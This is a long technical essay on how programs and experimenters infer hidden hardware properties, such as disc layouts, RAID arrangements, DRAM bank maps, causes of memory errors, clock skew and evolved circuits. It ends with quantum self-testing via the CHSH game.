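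On a 3-terabyte Toshiba drive, neighbouring tracks are about 80 nanometres apart, too close for tracks on different surfaces to line up. When one head is over the first track on its surface, the head on the next surface is over the 39th track of its own group, so switching heads also means moving across tens of tracks. Newer drives therefore usually fill hundreds or thousands of neighbouring tracks on one surface before they switch to another. Skippy covers so few tracks that on such a drive it could finish its run without leaving the first surface.

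Wong's basic measurement requires no assumptions about the drive's layout. He turned off the drive's cache, read one sector and then another, and timed the delay between them. If the delay is 19.5 milliseconds on a drive that turns once every 8.33 milliseconds, two full turns account for 16.67 milliseconds. The remaining 2.83 milliseconds are 34 per cent of a turn, so the second sector is 122 degrees round from the first. He could usually measure the angle to within about 0.1 degrees.

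Wong finds the end of a track by looking for an unusually large change of angle between neighbouring sectors, caused by the offset between tracks. To find how far the arm must move to reach a track, he searches the track for the sector with the shortest delay, which passes under the head just after the head arrives. Longer movements normally take more time, so this delay indicates the track's distance from the starting point. On the 5-terabyte drive, the delays rose and fell as the data moved inwards on one surface and outwards on the next, and the number of sectors per track repeated a cycle of ten values. He concluded that the drive had ten surfaces.

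Timing a disc drive gives angles and counts but not lengths, because the same delays could come from a large platter or a small one. Wong had to estimate the size of the platters from photographs to work out that the tracks were 80 nanometres apart.

### Damage that the drive conceals

A drive's firmware (its built-in software) skips defective areas when it numbers the sectors. The skipped sectors appear as holes on a map of angles. Wong found a drive where some holes took up more than 90 per cent of a track.

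Skipped tracks are harder to detect, because the numbering continues without a gap on the next good track. On a Seagate drive, Wong noticed a sudden change in the pattern of starting angles. Using the tracks on another surface as a ruler, he estimated that 27 tracks were missing, but the angles suggested 28. He thinks 28 is more likely but says he can't prove it.

The defects also caused errors in Wong's program, which sometimes identified a hole as the end of a track. He ran it ten times on one damaged area and got ten different results. On a Samsung drive, a track with only 6 sectors comes just before one with 386. The program predicted a track of 392 sectors, found a boundary at the predicted position and missed the one after the first 6 sectors. Repeating the measurement wouldn't have exposed this error, because the timings were correct. Wong noticed it by inspecting the results, and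 he had to correct some track boundaries by hand on every drive.

### Counting the discs in an array

A RAID array combines several drives so that they look like one. *Deconstructing Storage Arrays* (Denehy, Bent and colleagues, 2004) describes Shear, a program that works out how the drives are arranged. An array can handle requests to different drives at the same time, but requests to the same drive have to wait for one another. If a large number of simultaneous reads finish slowly, they probably went to the same drive.

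Suppose an array has four drives and puts 16 kilobytes on each in turn before returning to the first. Without being given this layout, Shear reads from random places that are all a multiple of some distance apart, and tries one distance after another. At 32 kilobytes, the reads fall on only two of the drives and take longer than usual. At 64 kilobytes, they all fall on one drive and take longest. The same happens at 128 and 192 kilobytes, so Shear takes the greatest common divisor of 64, 128 and 192, which is 64 kilobytes, as the length of the repeating pattern.

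Shear then looks for boundaries by reading from both sides of a point within the pattern. The reads are fast only if the two sides are on different drives, which here happens every 16 kilobytes, so the pattern has four pieces. Finally, Shear reads the pieces in pairs. No two of them slow each other down, so there must be four drives.

This counts only the drives that hold separate data. In a mirrored array, where each drive has an exact copy, six drives look like three. Shear therefore compares reading with writing. A mirrored array can split reads between the two copies but has to write to both, so it reads about twice as fast as it writes. Other arrays store parity, an extra block from which they can reconstruct the data if a drive fails. Each parity bit is the exclusive or (XOR) of the corresponding data bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. To change one block, the array normally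 reads the old data and the old parity, then writes new versions of both. These four operations make writing about four times slower than reading.

With five or six drives, the parity software in Linux gave a ratio of nearly five. Shear detected this inefficiency, but Denehy and colleagues needed access to the layer below to explain it. They traced the drives' activity and read the source code, and found that the software was reading more blocks than it needed to.

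Shear can't distinguish a two-drive parity array from a mirrored pair. With only one data block to protect, the parity is a copy of that block, so the two arrays store the same data and behave the same way. Shear also can't analyse an array that moves data between drives while running, because it assumes a fixed, repeating pattern.

Once Shear has found the boundaries, a program can direct all its requests to one drive in the array. The researchers did this with a modified version of Skippy and got nearly the same graph as from a standalone drive. They had to identify the upper layer before they could measure the one below it.

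### Memory banks and an XOR

Timing can also reveal how a computer distributes data in its main memory. Memory chips have several banks, each a grid of cells in rows and columns. To read a cell, a bank first copies the cell's whole row into a buffer, which makes further reads from that row quick. A read from a different row of the same bank takes longer because the bank has to close the first row before opening the other. Separate banks can each keep a row open.

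A program can read two addresses alternately, making sure that neither read comes from a cache. If the reads are slow, the addresses are probably in different rows of the same bank. If they are fast, the addresses are either in the same row or in different banks.

The memory controller, usually part of the processor, maps each address to a location in memory. It often calculates the bank as an XOR of several address bits, which spreads regular patterns of access over the banks. A toy memory with 16 addresses can illustrate how a program recovers such a rule. Each address has four bits, x₃x₂x₁x₀. The memory has two banks, and x₃ XOR x₁ gives the bank, x₃x₂ the row, and x₀ the column.

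The program knows none of this. It pairs address 0000 with each of the others and finds six that are slow: 0100, 0101, 1010, 1011, 1110 and 1111. It assumes that the bank is an XOR of some of the bits but doesn't know which. Let m₃ be 1 if x₃ is part of the XOR and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for the other bits. Address 0000 is always in bank 0, so every address that is slow with it must also be in bank 0. In arithmetic with only two values, where 1 + 1 = 0, this gives one equation for each slow address:

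- 0100 gives m₂ = 0.
- 0101 gives m₂ + m₀ = 0, so m₀ = 0.
- 1010 gives m₃ + m₁ = 0, so m₃ = m₁.

The other three addresses add nothing new. Either all four values are 0, which would mean there is only one bank, or m₃ and m₁ are both 1. The nine fast pairs can't all be in the same row, because 0010 and 0110 are both fast with 0000 but slow with each other. This rules out a single bank, so the bank is x₃ XOR x₁.

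The program can't recover the row numbers in the same way. It would get the same delays if the row were x₁x₂ instead of x₃x₂. In bank 0, x₁ and x₃ are always equal, and in bank 1 they are always opposite, so the change only renumbers the rows of bank 1. Engineers who study bit flips in memory need to know which rows are physically next to each other, and these delays don't show that.

A similar ambiguity affects larger memories. If two XORs select one of four banks, any slow pair must agree on both, and therefore on the XOR of the two. The equations then have three non-zero solutions, and any two of these identify the banks equally well. In real memory, though, one bit may select a channel (a separate connection to the processor), while another selects a bank within a chip.

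Two methods from 2025 address these problems. *Knock-Knock* treats the recovery of real memory maps as linear algebra of this kind. Each additional address bit doubles the work of trying every combination of bits, but the work of solving the equations grows much more slowly. *Knock-Knock* also recovers the rows, by adding hypotheses about how the hardware assigns them. *Sudoku* separates the rules for channels, banks and other components using additional timing effects, including the regular pauses in which memory refreshes its cells.

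Anyone who has recovered a map can test it on pairs of addresses that weren't used to recover it. In the toy memory, the map predicts that 0011 and 1001 are slow together, because they differ only in x₃ and x₁. Successful predictions support the rule for banks, but they can't distinguish between maps that predict the same delays. That would require other evidence, such as electrical signals on the wires between the processor and the memory. Peter Pessl and colleagues, in *DRAMA* (2016), used both timing and probes on these wires.

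### Noise, remapping and equal delays

In the toy calculation, wrongly recording one pair as slow can do more damage than missing several slow pairs. If the program misses the slow pair 0000 and 0100, it loses nothing, because 1010 and 1110 together still imply that m₂ is 0. But if an unrelated pause makes 0010 look slow, the program adds the equation m₁ = 0, which forces m₃ to be 0 as well and rules out the correct answer. To reduce such errors, the program can repeat each test, or look for a rule that fits most of the slow pairs instead of all of them.

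If the controller held back every reply until the slowest one would have been ready, no pair would stand out as slow, so the program would have no equations and all 16 combinations of m₃, m₂, m₁ and m₀ would remain possible. More measurements wouldn't help. The drawback is that the memory would always run at its slowest speed. A disc drive's cache also hides timing differences, though unintentionally, because a sector already in the cache arrives quickly wherever it is on the disc. Wong could switch off the cache on all his drives except a Maxtor. That drive's cache helped only with repeated reads of one sector, so he alternated between two sectors.

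When firmware remaps sectors, the measured delays are still accurate, but a sector's number no longer reliably indicates its physical location. Repeating the measurement reduces noise but would reproduce this kind of error. Wong detected missing tracks by comparing quantities that should have changed together, such as the starting angles and the time the arm took to move.

### What the researchers already knew

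All these methods work by excluding most possibilities in advance. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign the toy memory's 16 addresses to two banks, but only 16 of them are XORs of address bits (counting the one that puts every address in bank 0). Three equations are enough because the program searches only those 16. If a controller used a different kind of rule, such as the remainder after division by three, the program could not find it.

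The cache learner needed the fewest assumptions about the rule itself, since it could in principle recover any deterministic policy with a manageable number of states, but learning pseudo-LRU with eight lines took more than 50,000 queries. Vila and colleagues describe an alternative by Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke, who compared the hardware's response to random sequences with about 300 simulated policies. This method can't identify a policy that isn't on the list and doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but they found it highly efficient and accurate in practice. Shear falls between the two. It compares its measurements with known arrangements, and if none fits, it reports the arrangement as unknown but still gives the number of drives it has found.

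The researchers also had more access than most programs do. Skippy and Shear bypass the file system and address the storage device directly. The memory methods need physical addresses, but an ordinary program has only virtual ones, which the operating system translates. On most PCs, this translation normally leaves only the lowest 12 bits unchanged. If a bank depends on bits 14 and 18, the program can measure the conflicts but can't determine which physical addresses caused them. With 2-megabyte pages, which some operating systems offer, the lowest 21 bits stay the same, and the program could recover that rule but not one that also used bit 25.

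## Transistors and the physical causes of computing errors

Logic gates lie beneath the caches and memory banks, and transistors lie beneath the gates. A program can use timing to learn how engineers have arranged millions of gates, but it has much more trouble learning about the physics inside a single gate, because the gate removes most of the evidence.

Consider an inverter, the gate that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Suppose it runs on 1 volt and its output in volts is

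0.5 − 10 × (input − 0.5),

cut off at 0 and 1. Inputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 volts all give exactly 1 volt. If noise raises a 0 as far as 0.48 volts, the output is 0.7 volts, and a second inverter turns that into a clean 0. Real gates have smoother curves but work in the same way. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes them as high-gain arrangements of a few transistors. High gain means that a small change near the middle of the range has a large effect on the output, so the transistors are usually at one extreme or the other.

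Engineers call this signal restoration. It lets a signal pass through thousands of gates without accumulating noise, but it prevents a program from distinguishing 0.1 volts from 0.4. The program can still detect a disturbance large enough to turn a 0 into a 1. It may also detect gradual clock drift and delays, since gates switch more slowly at low voltages. These effects depend on what is physically happening to the chip, whereas rounding is part of the design and gives the same answer every time.

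### Disturbed neighbours

Errors can show which rows of cells in a computer's main memory are physically next to each other, which timing the memory doesn't show. Main memory is DRAM, in which each cell stores a bit as an electric charge that leaks away unless the memory refreshes it many times a second. Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed in the laboratory that opening the same row repeatedly between refreshes can flip bits in nearby rows, an effect now known as row hammer.

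To test whether row numbers follow the physical order, a program could fill the memory with known values and then read row 12 many thousands of times, alternating with a distant row in the same bank so that the bank has to keep reopening row 12. The numbering probably follows the physical order if bits change in rows 11 and 13, but not if they change in rows 9 and 13. Repeating the test with a different distant row would show whether row 12 or the distant row caused each flip. A row without flips may still be a neighbour, because some cells withstand the disturbance.

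Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2015), in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, found a similar pattern in ordinary use. On Hopper, a supercomputer in Oakland, California, one fault caused errors in several columns of three consecutive rows. They didn't examine the part to find the cause, so they couldn't be certain it was row hammer, which the industry identified only after Hopper was designed. The memory's error correction repaired all the errors, so a program that had access only to its own data would not have detected them.

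### One fault, a million errors

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. The common version, SEC-DED, repairs any single wrong bit in a word of memory and detects any two wrong bits. A stronger version, chipkill-correct, repairs any error that comes from a single memory chip. The hardware records the errors it corrects, and the operating system copies these records to a log.

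*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) analysed two and a half years of DRAM errors on Google's servers. *DRAM Error Rates* (Tsai, 2009) gives the study's mean as 3,751 correctable errors per memory module per year, hundreds to thousands of times higher than people had expected.

Sridharan and colleagues object that this counts errors rather than faults. A fault is an underlying cause, such as a cell stuck at 1, and an error is a wrong value that results from it. A program that reads a stuck cell a million times can get a million errors from one fault. The log is also incomplete, because the hardware can hold only one corrected error at a time and discards the others until the operating system next checks, typically every few seconds. The logged count therefore depends partly on how often the operating system checks.

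Counting errors and counting faults can rank the same machines in opposite orders. Hopper logged errors at slightly more than four times the rate of Cielo, a similar supercomputer at Los Alamos, New Mexico, but it had only 25 faults per billion chip-hours, compared with Cielo's 40. To count faults separately from errors, the researchers treated each faulty chip as having a single fault. They classified the fault as permanent if it produced errors again after the hardware had rewritten the memory with correct data, and as transient otherwise.

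### Telling a mountain from the coast

Los Alamos is about 2,200 metres above sea level, where there is less air to stop the neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. These neutrons can flip bits. *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory* (Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues, 2013) compares faults in SRAM on Cielo, at Los Alamos, and Jaguar, a supercomputer at about 260 metres in Tennessee, where the flow of neutrons was 4.39 times weaker. SRAM is the memory in processor caches, and it holds each bit in a small circuit instead of as a charge. Computerworld's *SC13* reports that Cielo had 735 transient faults in its L3 caches for every 219 on Jaguar, a ratio of about 3.4. The ratio would have this value if neutrons caused 70 per cent of Jaguar's faults and something unrelated to altitude caused the rest.

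In DRAM, the effect of altitude depended on the manufacturer. Sridharan and colleagues give these rates of transient single-bit faults per billion chip-hours, with the manufacturers' names withheld:

| Manufacturer | Oakland (Hopper) | Los Alamos (Cielo) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18.75 | 31.85 |
| B | 9.70 | 15.61 |
| C | 7.93 | 6.10 |

Suppose a program has the use of one computer from either site, with 288 memory chips from manufacturer A, and wants to know where it is. It fills the memory with a known pattern, reads it back regularly and counts the flips. If faults occur independently at a rate of λ per billion chip-hours, the number N after T billion chip-hours follows a Poisson distribution,

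P(N = k) = e^(−λT) (λT)ᵏ / k!,

which has a mean of λT and a standard deviation of √(λT). After 1.6 billion chip-hours, the program should expect 30 faults in Oakland, give or take 5.5, and 51 at Los Alamos, give or take 7.1. If it guesses Los Alamos whenever it has counted 40 or more, it will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time at either site.

With 288 chips, this would take about 630 years. All 8,568 of Cielo's computers together could do it in 27 days if each had the same amount of memory. The program would also have to know who made its chips, because manufacturer A's chips have more faults at sea level than B's have on the mountain. Counting faults in C's chips wouldn't help, because those faults were no more common at Los Alamos.

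If the program can read the log, error correction helps, because the hardware finds the flips, including those in other programs' data. If it can't, SEC-DED hides every single-bit fault, which reduces both expected counts to zero and leaves only larger faults to detect. Manufacturer A's chips had transient faults that caused errors across a whole bank at a rate of 14.65 per billion chip-hours at Los Alamos, but had none in Oakland. If all such faults got past the code and never happened at sea level, a single one would show that the machine was at a higher altitude, and a program at Los Alamos would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one within about 80 years.

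Hiding the common faults would therefore make the test quicker, though perhaps not by that much. Hopper's record for manufacturer A covers only 0.96 billion chip-hours, so the true rate in Oakland could be about 3 faults per billion chip-hours even though Hopper recorded none. At that rate, the program would need about 250 years. Chipkill-correct, which Cielo used, would repair these faults as well, since each affects a single chip, and the program would have almost nothing to count.

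### From errors to particles

Explaining these counts by neutrons requires knowledge of physics, but an agent without it could still learn something about the cause from inside the machine. Rewriting a flipped cell corrects a transient fault, so nothing has broken. Sridharan and colleagues found that Cielo's permanent faults became rarer as the memory aged while its transient faults continued at a steady rate, which suggests that the two have different causes. They also found that a computer with one faulty chip was no more likely than others to develop another. From this evidence, the agent could reasonably claim to have detected brief, separate events that happen at random times and places in its memory.

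In the late 1970s, random failures appeared in one of Intel's 4-kilobit memory chips (Rauch, *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*). May and Woods (1979), who worked at Intel, traced them to alpha particles from small amounts of uranium and thorium in the chip's ceramic packaging. An alpha particle with 5 million electronvolts of energy frees about 1.4 million electrons in silicon, since freeing each one takes about 3.6 electronvolts. If enough of these electrons collect in one memory cell, the stored bit flips.

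A program could have discovered that the failures were random and left no damage, but the later steps needed equipment outside the machine. May and Woods exposed chips to polonium, thorium and uranium to see whether alpha particles from known sources caused the same errors, and they had to measure the radioactivity of the packaging. They also used the chip's design and the physics of silicon to explain how freed electrons flip a bit.

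Engineers initially thought that alpha particles and electronic noise were the only important causes. In 1979 James Ziegler of IBM proposed that cosmic rays were another. O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues (1996), in *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories*, describe how IBM separated the causes by moving chips around. The first chip was unusually sensitive and also had polonium-210 on it, which has a half-life of 138 days. They wrote its error rate after t days as

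A × 2^(−t/138) + B + C,

where A is the initial contribution from polonium, B comes from longer-lived radioactive elements and noise, and C comes from cosmic rays. IBM measured the chips in Vermont, then 200 metres underground in Kansas, where C is practically zero, and later in Vermont again. This gave three equations for the three unknowns. Measurements in Colorado then showed that C was more than ten times larger at 3.1 kilometres than near sea level.

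An agent that stayed in Vermont could have seen the error rate fall. Given enough data, it could have fitted the curve and recovered the 138 days, though not the name of the element. It could not have separated B from C by counting errors, because the curve depends only on their sum. Some events flipped up to five bits in adjacent lines of the chip, and this happened more than twice as often when cosmic rays dominated as when alpha particles did. That difference might have led the agent to suspect that there were two kinds of event, but it would have needed an example of each kind by itself to work out how much each contributed.

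The underground test was more decisive with a commercial 4-megabit chip. O'Gorman and colleagues counted 24 errors in 4.04 million chip-hours near sea level. They then moved the same chips to a vault under about 20 metres of rock and counted none in 5.07 million chip-hours. If the rock had made no difference, the probability of all 24 errors occurring before the move would be (4.04 / 9.11)²⁴, or about one in 300 million.

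In Colorado, IBM built a concrete box around some of the chips. Concrete overhead reduced the errors from cosmic rays, but concrete at the sides had no noticeable effect, so most of the particles causing the errors came from above. In aircraft at an altitude of 9 kilometres, one type of chip had about 1.4 times as many errors at latitudes of 54 to 60 degrees as at 44 to 50 degrees, because the Earth's magnetic field keeps out more cosmic rays nearer the equator.

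If someone carried an agent to these places and told it where it was each time, it could discover the same regularities without knowing any physics. It might then propose that something arrives from above in separate pieces, that rock and concrete absorb it, and that it is more common towards the poles. This is a good part of the idea of a particle, but the agent would know these particles only as a cause of its own errors. IBM also exposed the chips to beams of protons and neutrons and used the results to predict the chips' error rates at ground level, which came within about 30 per cent of the measured rates. This agreement is much stronger evidence, because it connects the errors to particles that physicists can produce and measure without the chip.

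Even with this knowledge, engineers had to revise their explanations as chips changed. Lage (1993) argued that cosmic rays had become the main cause of transient errors in advanced SRAM, because newer designs collected less charge from an alpha particle and manufacturers were using purer materials. Someone who knew only the old explanation could have kept blaming alpha particles from the packaging, since a flipped bit looks the same whichever particle flipped it.

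### Cores that compute wrongly

A neutron can flip a bit in any chip, but some errors come from a defect in one particular chip. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, call a processor core "mercurial" if it sometimes computes wrongly without reporting a problem. kevins981 (2021), in *#18 Cores that don't count*, recounts how Google discovered such cores. After a harmless software change made servers use certain instructions more often, Google's clusters began to produce wrong results, which came from a small number of machines. Reid (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, notes that Google and Facebook were both finding a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines.

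A program could detect a mercurial core by running the same calculation on several cores. If the same core repeatedly gives a different result from the rest, a defect in that core is a more likely cause than a software bug or a particle strike. The program could then look for instructions that fail only on that core. If several fail together, they may share a damaged circuit. To identify the circuit, the program would need to know which circuits the processor uses for each instruction.

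A program confined to one core can't make this comparison. It could check a calculation by reversing it, for example by decrypting a message it had just encrypted. But if the defect affected both operations, the two mistakes might cancel. The program would then get its original message back, and the error in the encrypted version could be detected only by using another machine.

### Temperature from a drifting clock

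A program can detect changes in a computer's temperature even when they cause no errors. Most computers keep time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal, which speed up or slow down slightly as the crystal's temperature changes. Murdoch (2006), in *Hot or Not*, used this to attack Tor, a network that hides the location of servers. The attacker sends a hidden server many requests, which heats it up, and watches the timestamps from several computers that might be the server to see whose clock changes speed at the same time.

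The measured quantity is skew, the rate at which one clock gains or loses time relative to another. A skew of one part per million is 86 milliseconds a day. According to Murdoch, a computer's skew usually stays within 1 or 2 parts per million, but different computers can vary by up to 50 parts per million in either direction. Skew alone therefore gives 4 to 6 bits of identifying information, enough to distinguish 16 to 64 computers.

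Small changes in clock skew take a long time to measure. Zander and Murdoch (2008) identify variable network delays and timestamp rounding as the two main sources of noise. If a clock reports whole milliseconds, a change of 0.1 parts per million takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to shift its reading by one millisecond. In *An improved clock-skew measurement technique for revealing hidden services* (Light Blue Touchpaper), Murdoch estimates that a good enough measurement takes hours to days, even with a sample every few seconds.

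A program could try the same experiment on its own machine if it had access to a clock elsewhere. It could alternate between an hour of heavy computation and an hour of idling, comparing the two clocks throughout. If the skew repeatedly followed a schedule the program had chosen at random, the change would almost certainly be in its own machine rather than the other clock, and the program could infer that its workload affects its clock. It would need some knowledge of quartz to attribute this effect to heat, and a thermometer for calibration to express the result in degrees.

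### Thompson's evolved circuit

In an experiment he presented in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed that a process that uses no knowledge of electronics can exploit physical effects below the level of gates. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had none and had to consist entirely of logic cells that respond within a few nanoseconds, far less than the waves' periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

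Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can take on different functions and connections under software control. He limited the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. A genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string into the real chip, played the chip five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings, choosing higher-scoring strings more often. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

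Thompson then fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, keeping each change only if the circuit still worked as well. The circuit needed 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no connected path through which they could influence the circuit's output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, although no other cell used the fixed output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

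The circuit also relied on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius it had been exposed to during the experiment, but began to make mistakes when Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows. When he loaded the same configuration into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the algorithm had restored perfect performance.

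Signal restoration didn't prevent these effects from influencing Thompson's algorithm, because the algorithm wasn't limited to the connections engineers use to keep transistors fully on or fully off. During the run, Thompson saw intermediate voltages and waveforms that couldn't be read as ones and zeros. The score depended on how the real silicon behaved, so any physical effect that improved the score could survive into the next generation.

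None of this required the algorithm to infer anything about physics. It received one number for each circuit, and nothing in the algorithm or the 1,800 bits represented a voltage, a temperature or a coupling between cells. The final string arguably contains information about the chip, since evolution on another chip would probably have produced a different one, but the algorithm couldn't use that information to predict how the circuit would behave in the heat or in another corner of the chip. It could only load the string and measure the result. Thompson detected an interaction outside the wiring because he had a diagram of the connections and saw that it couldn't account for what happened.

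## Quantum devices tested by their answers alone

In the cases so far, several mechanisms could have produced the same evidence, and experimenters needed background knowledge to choose between them. Quantum theory allows a stronger inference, because some statistics have essentially only one quantum explanation. If two devices that can't communicate produce such statistics, an experimenter can work out from their answers alone what state they share and how they measure it.

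### A game for two boxes

The simplest example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A referee has two boxes in different places. In each round, the referee tosses two coins and gives the left box a bit x and the right box a bit y. The boxes return bits a and b, and neither has access to the other's input. If x and y are both 1, the boxes win when a and b differ. In the other three cases, they win when a and b are the same.

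Two ordinary computers can win three quarters of the rounds by always answering 0, and they can't do better. Suppose the left box answers a₀ to question 0 and a₁ to question 1, and the right box answers b₀ and b₁. To win every round, they would need

a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁.

The three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts the inequality, so every fixed plan loses on at least one of the four pairs of questions. The boxes could use a shared list of random numbers to change plans between rounds, but their score would then be an average of scores no higher than 75 per cent.

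Quantum boxes can do better, using a strategy that Cleve, Høyer and colleagues describe in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*. In a version with light, each box receives one photon from an entangled pair, which means that separate descriptions of the two photons can't capture their joint state. Each box measures its photon's polarisation at an angle that depends on the question. If the two angles differ by δ, the answers match with probability cos² δ.

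| x, y | Left angle | Right angle | Difference | To win, answers must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | match |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | match |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | match |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | differ |

For the first three pairs, the boxes win with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85.4 per cent. For the last pair, the answers match only 14.6 per cent of the time, so the boxes again win 85.4 per cent of the time. Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy can win more often. Each box's answers look like coin tosses, whatever question the other box gets, so the boxes can't use the photons to send messages. The pattern appears only when the referee compares the two lists.

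### From the score to the state

Physicists usually give the score as

S = E₀₀ + E₀₁ + E₁₀ − E₁₁,

where E₀₁, for example, is the probability that the answers match when x is 0 and y is 1, minus the probability that they differ. The proportion of wins is (4 + S)/8, so 75 per cent corresponds to S = 2 and the quantum maximum to S = 2√2, about 2.83. Any S above 2 shows that the boxes share entanglement, if they are quantum devices that can't communicate. This is detection. Self-testing goes further and identifies the entangled state and the measurements.

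Mayers and Yao introduced the term "self-testing" in *Self testing quantum apparatus* (2004). In their test, each of two measuring devices has three possible settings. If all nine combinations of settings produce the right probabilities, the source and both devices must match their specification, apart from a change of mathematical description on each side. *Self-testing of quantum systems*, a review by Šupić and Bowles (2019), shows how to reach a similar conclusion from the maximum CHSH score alone.

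Their proof writes the answers as +1 and −1. Quantum theory represents the left box's two measurements by operators A₀ and A₁ and the right box's by B₀ and B₁. The square of each operator is 1, because the square of either answer is 1. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

2√2 − (A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁) = (1/√2) × [((A₀ + A₁)/√2 − B₀)² + ((A₀ − A₁)/√2 − B₁)²].

The average value of the expression in round brackets on the left is S. The squares on the right can't have a negative average, so S can't exceed 2√2. If S is exactly 2√2, both squares must average zero. B₀ must then act on the boxes' shared state as (A₀ + A₁)/√2 does, and B₁ as (A₀ − A₁)/√2 does. It follows that B₀B₁ = −B₁B₀ on that state.

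Ordinary non-zero numbers can't satisfy this equation, but the operators for some pairs of quantum measurements can, such as those for a photon's polarisation at 0° and at 45°. A photon that is certain to give one answer at 0° is equally likely to give either answer at 45°. The maximum score therefore shows that each box performs one of two measurements that are as incompatible as quantum theory allows.

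Šupić and Bowles then use the operators to construct a procedure that would move the entangled state out of the boxes and into two new qubits (the quantum version of bits), one beside each box. The procedure works whatever the boxes are made of. It acts on each box separately, so it can't create entanglement that wasn't already there. The proof that the procedure would work justifies saying that the boxes share this particular state, so nobody has to carry it out.

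### What remains undetermined

The answers determine the form of the state but not which physical system is in that state. Two energy levels of an atom could replace a photon's two polarisations without changing the statistics the referee sees. Turning a photon and the equipment that measures it by the same angle also leaves the statistics unchanged. The referee can't detect anything in a box that the measurements don't affect, such as a thousand unused photons, which Mayers and Yao would count as "garbage".

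A further ambiguity arises because quantum theory uses complex numbers, which involve i, the square root of −1. Replacing i with −i throughout leaves every probability the same. This doesn't matter in the CHSH test, whose ideal measurements can all be written with real numbers. But if a test also includes circular polarisation, which needs complex numbers, the replacement swaps left-handed and right-handed polarisation in both boxes without changing the probabilities of the answers. *Generalized self-testing and the security of the 6-state protocol* (2010) shows that, for this reason, the Mayers–Yao test can't be directly extended to such measurements, but it can be extended if the two versions count as equivalent.

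These are all forms of behavioural equivalence, but they leave far fewer possibilities open than Moore's theorem does for a sealed classical machine, partly because self-testing assumes that quantum mechanics is correct. The self-testing theorem rules out every other quantum explanation of the maximum score, but not a different physical theory that predicts the same statistics.

### Imperfect scores

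Real boxes never reach the maximum, and the conclusion weakens quickly below it. Fidelity, the usual measure, is 100 per cent if the procedure would extract exactly the ideal state. The procedure can guarantee 50 per cent even for boxes with no entanglement, by discarding their contents and preparing two new, unentangled particles.

According to Kaniewski (2016), in *Analytic and nearly optimal self-testing bounds*, many earlier results applied only if the statistics were within about 0.0001 of the ideal. He proved that

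fidelity ≥ ½ + ½ × (S − 2.11)/(2.83 − 2.11),

with the constants rounded. This exceeds 50 per cent once the boxes win about 76.3 per cent of their rounds. Experiments in 2015 and 2016 reached S ≈ 2.4, or 80 per cent wins, which guarantees a fidelity of at least 70 per cent. The best earlier method had guaranteed 53.

A better proof couldn't raise this figure much. Suppose the boxes use the ideal state in 48 per cent of rounds and a classical plan in the rest. Their average score would also be S ≈ 2.4, but the fidelity would be at most 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.5, or 74 per cent. The score alone can't exclude this mixture, so no proof could guarantee more than 74 per cent.

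### Keeping the boxes apart

If the boxes can communicate, two ordinary computers can reproduce the quantum statistics exactly. In each round, the left box picks its answer at random and sends both its question and its answer to the right box. The right box works out which reply would win and gives it with probability 85.4 per cent, otherwise giving the other one. Every combination of answers then has the same probability as with the photons, so the referee can't tell the difference however many rounds are played.

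Evidence that the devices are separate must therefore come from something other than their answers. Mayers and Yao require each measuring device to be isolated from the other before it receives its setting and to stay isolated until after it has measured. They describe this as an assumption about whatever isolates the devices, not about the devices themselves.

The referee also has to count every round, including those in which a box gives no answer. Otherwise, the boxes could be programmed with a pair of questions and a winning pair of answers for each round, and each could give no answer when it received a different question. Both would answer in only a quarter of the rounds, but they would win all of those. The questions must also be unpredictable, since the boxes could otherwise be loaded with a list of winning answers.

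Storz, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Complete Self-Testing of a System of Remote Superconducting Qubits*, met these conditions with two superconducting circuits 30 metres apart. Each circuit was in its own refrigerator at about 0.015 degrees above absolute zero, and a cooled pipe carried a microwave photon between them to entangle them. They chose each circuit's question and recorded its answer within the roughly 100 nanoseconds that light takes to travel 30 metres, so no signal about one circuit's question could have reached the other circuit in time to affect its answer.

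The team ran 16,777,216 rounds in about 40 minutes and counted all of them. The average was S = 2.236, which corresponds to winning 77.95 per cent of rounds. With 99 per cent confidence, this guarantees a fidelity of at least 58.9 per cent for the state and 89.5 per cent for the measurements. The measurement figure is only 4.1 percentage points above the 85.4 per cent that a device can reach even if it can't violate the classical limit.

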